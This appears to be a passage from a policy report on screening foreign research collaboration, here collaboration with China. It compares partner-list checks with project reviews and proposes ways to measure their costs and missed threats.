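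Critics reply that collaboration also teaches Americans what their rivals can do. Scientists who work with a foreign laboratory learn which of its methods work and how good its equipment is, often years before a rival power would want anyone to know. Aghion and colleagues found that about a third of American papers in top journals have an author with a current or former Chinese affiliation. In August 2026, the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign ties. Philip Altbach, a higher education specialist at Boston College, then told Times Higher Education that the best policy was to maintain research ties with China and verify them (*Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*, 2026). He argued that these ties are more valuable than before because Chinese research is improving.

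A security official might answer that hosts decide what visitors see, and that finding out what a rival's army can do is a job for intelligence agencies. That is true of a weapons institute, but much less so of a university department that publishes most of its work and sends its students abroad. Critics therefore have a stronger case for ties with ordinary universities than for ties with places like the nuclear weapons academy's research centre.

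### How to compare the two kinds of screening

None of these studies compares entity screening with use screening. Cao and colleagues found that patents fell after Entity Listings, and Liu and colleagues found that they rose after the 2007 rule. These findings don't establish that entity screening slows a rival down while use screening speeds it up, because China's industry was much less advanced in 2007, and the 2007 rule covered particular products while a listing covers a particular firm.

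A research funder could compare the two methods by randomly assigning proposals with foreign partners to either a check of the partner against a list or a review of the project. Specialists would later judge how many of the refused proposals had been harmless, without knowing which method had been used. The funder would also record how long each method took and how many applicants gave up.

Misses would be much harder to measure, because harmful projects are rare. Suppose again that 1 proposal in 100 is harmful, and that the entity check catches 60 per cent of harmful proposals and the project review 70 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the funder would need about 350 harmful proposals on each route, which means about 35,000 proposals in total on each. No funder receives enough suitable applications. It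 could plant invented harmful proposals among the real ones, but these would test the checks only against tricks that their writers thought of.

Lost collaboration is easier to compare, because NSF's planned ban on listed partners applies to any subject, while Canada's rule applies only to sensitive ones. Researchers could track joint papers that universities on both countries' lists publish with Americans and Canadians, in sensitive and other fields, before and after the ban. If joint papers on earthquakes fell in the United States but not in Canada, the difference would be a fair estimate of the collaboration lost by screening partners regardless of the project. The comparison would work best if researchers began collecting data before the ban takes effect, because some American scientists are already avoiding listed partners.
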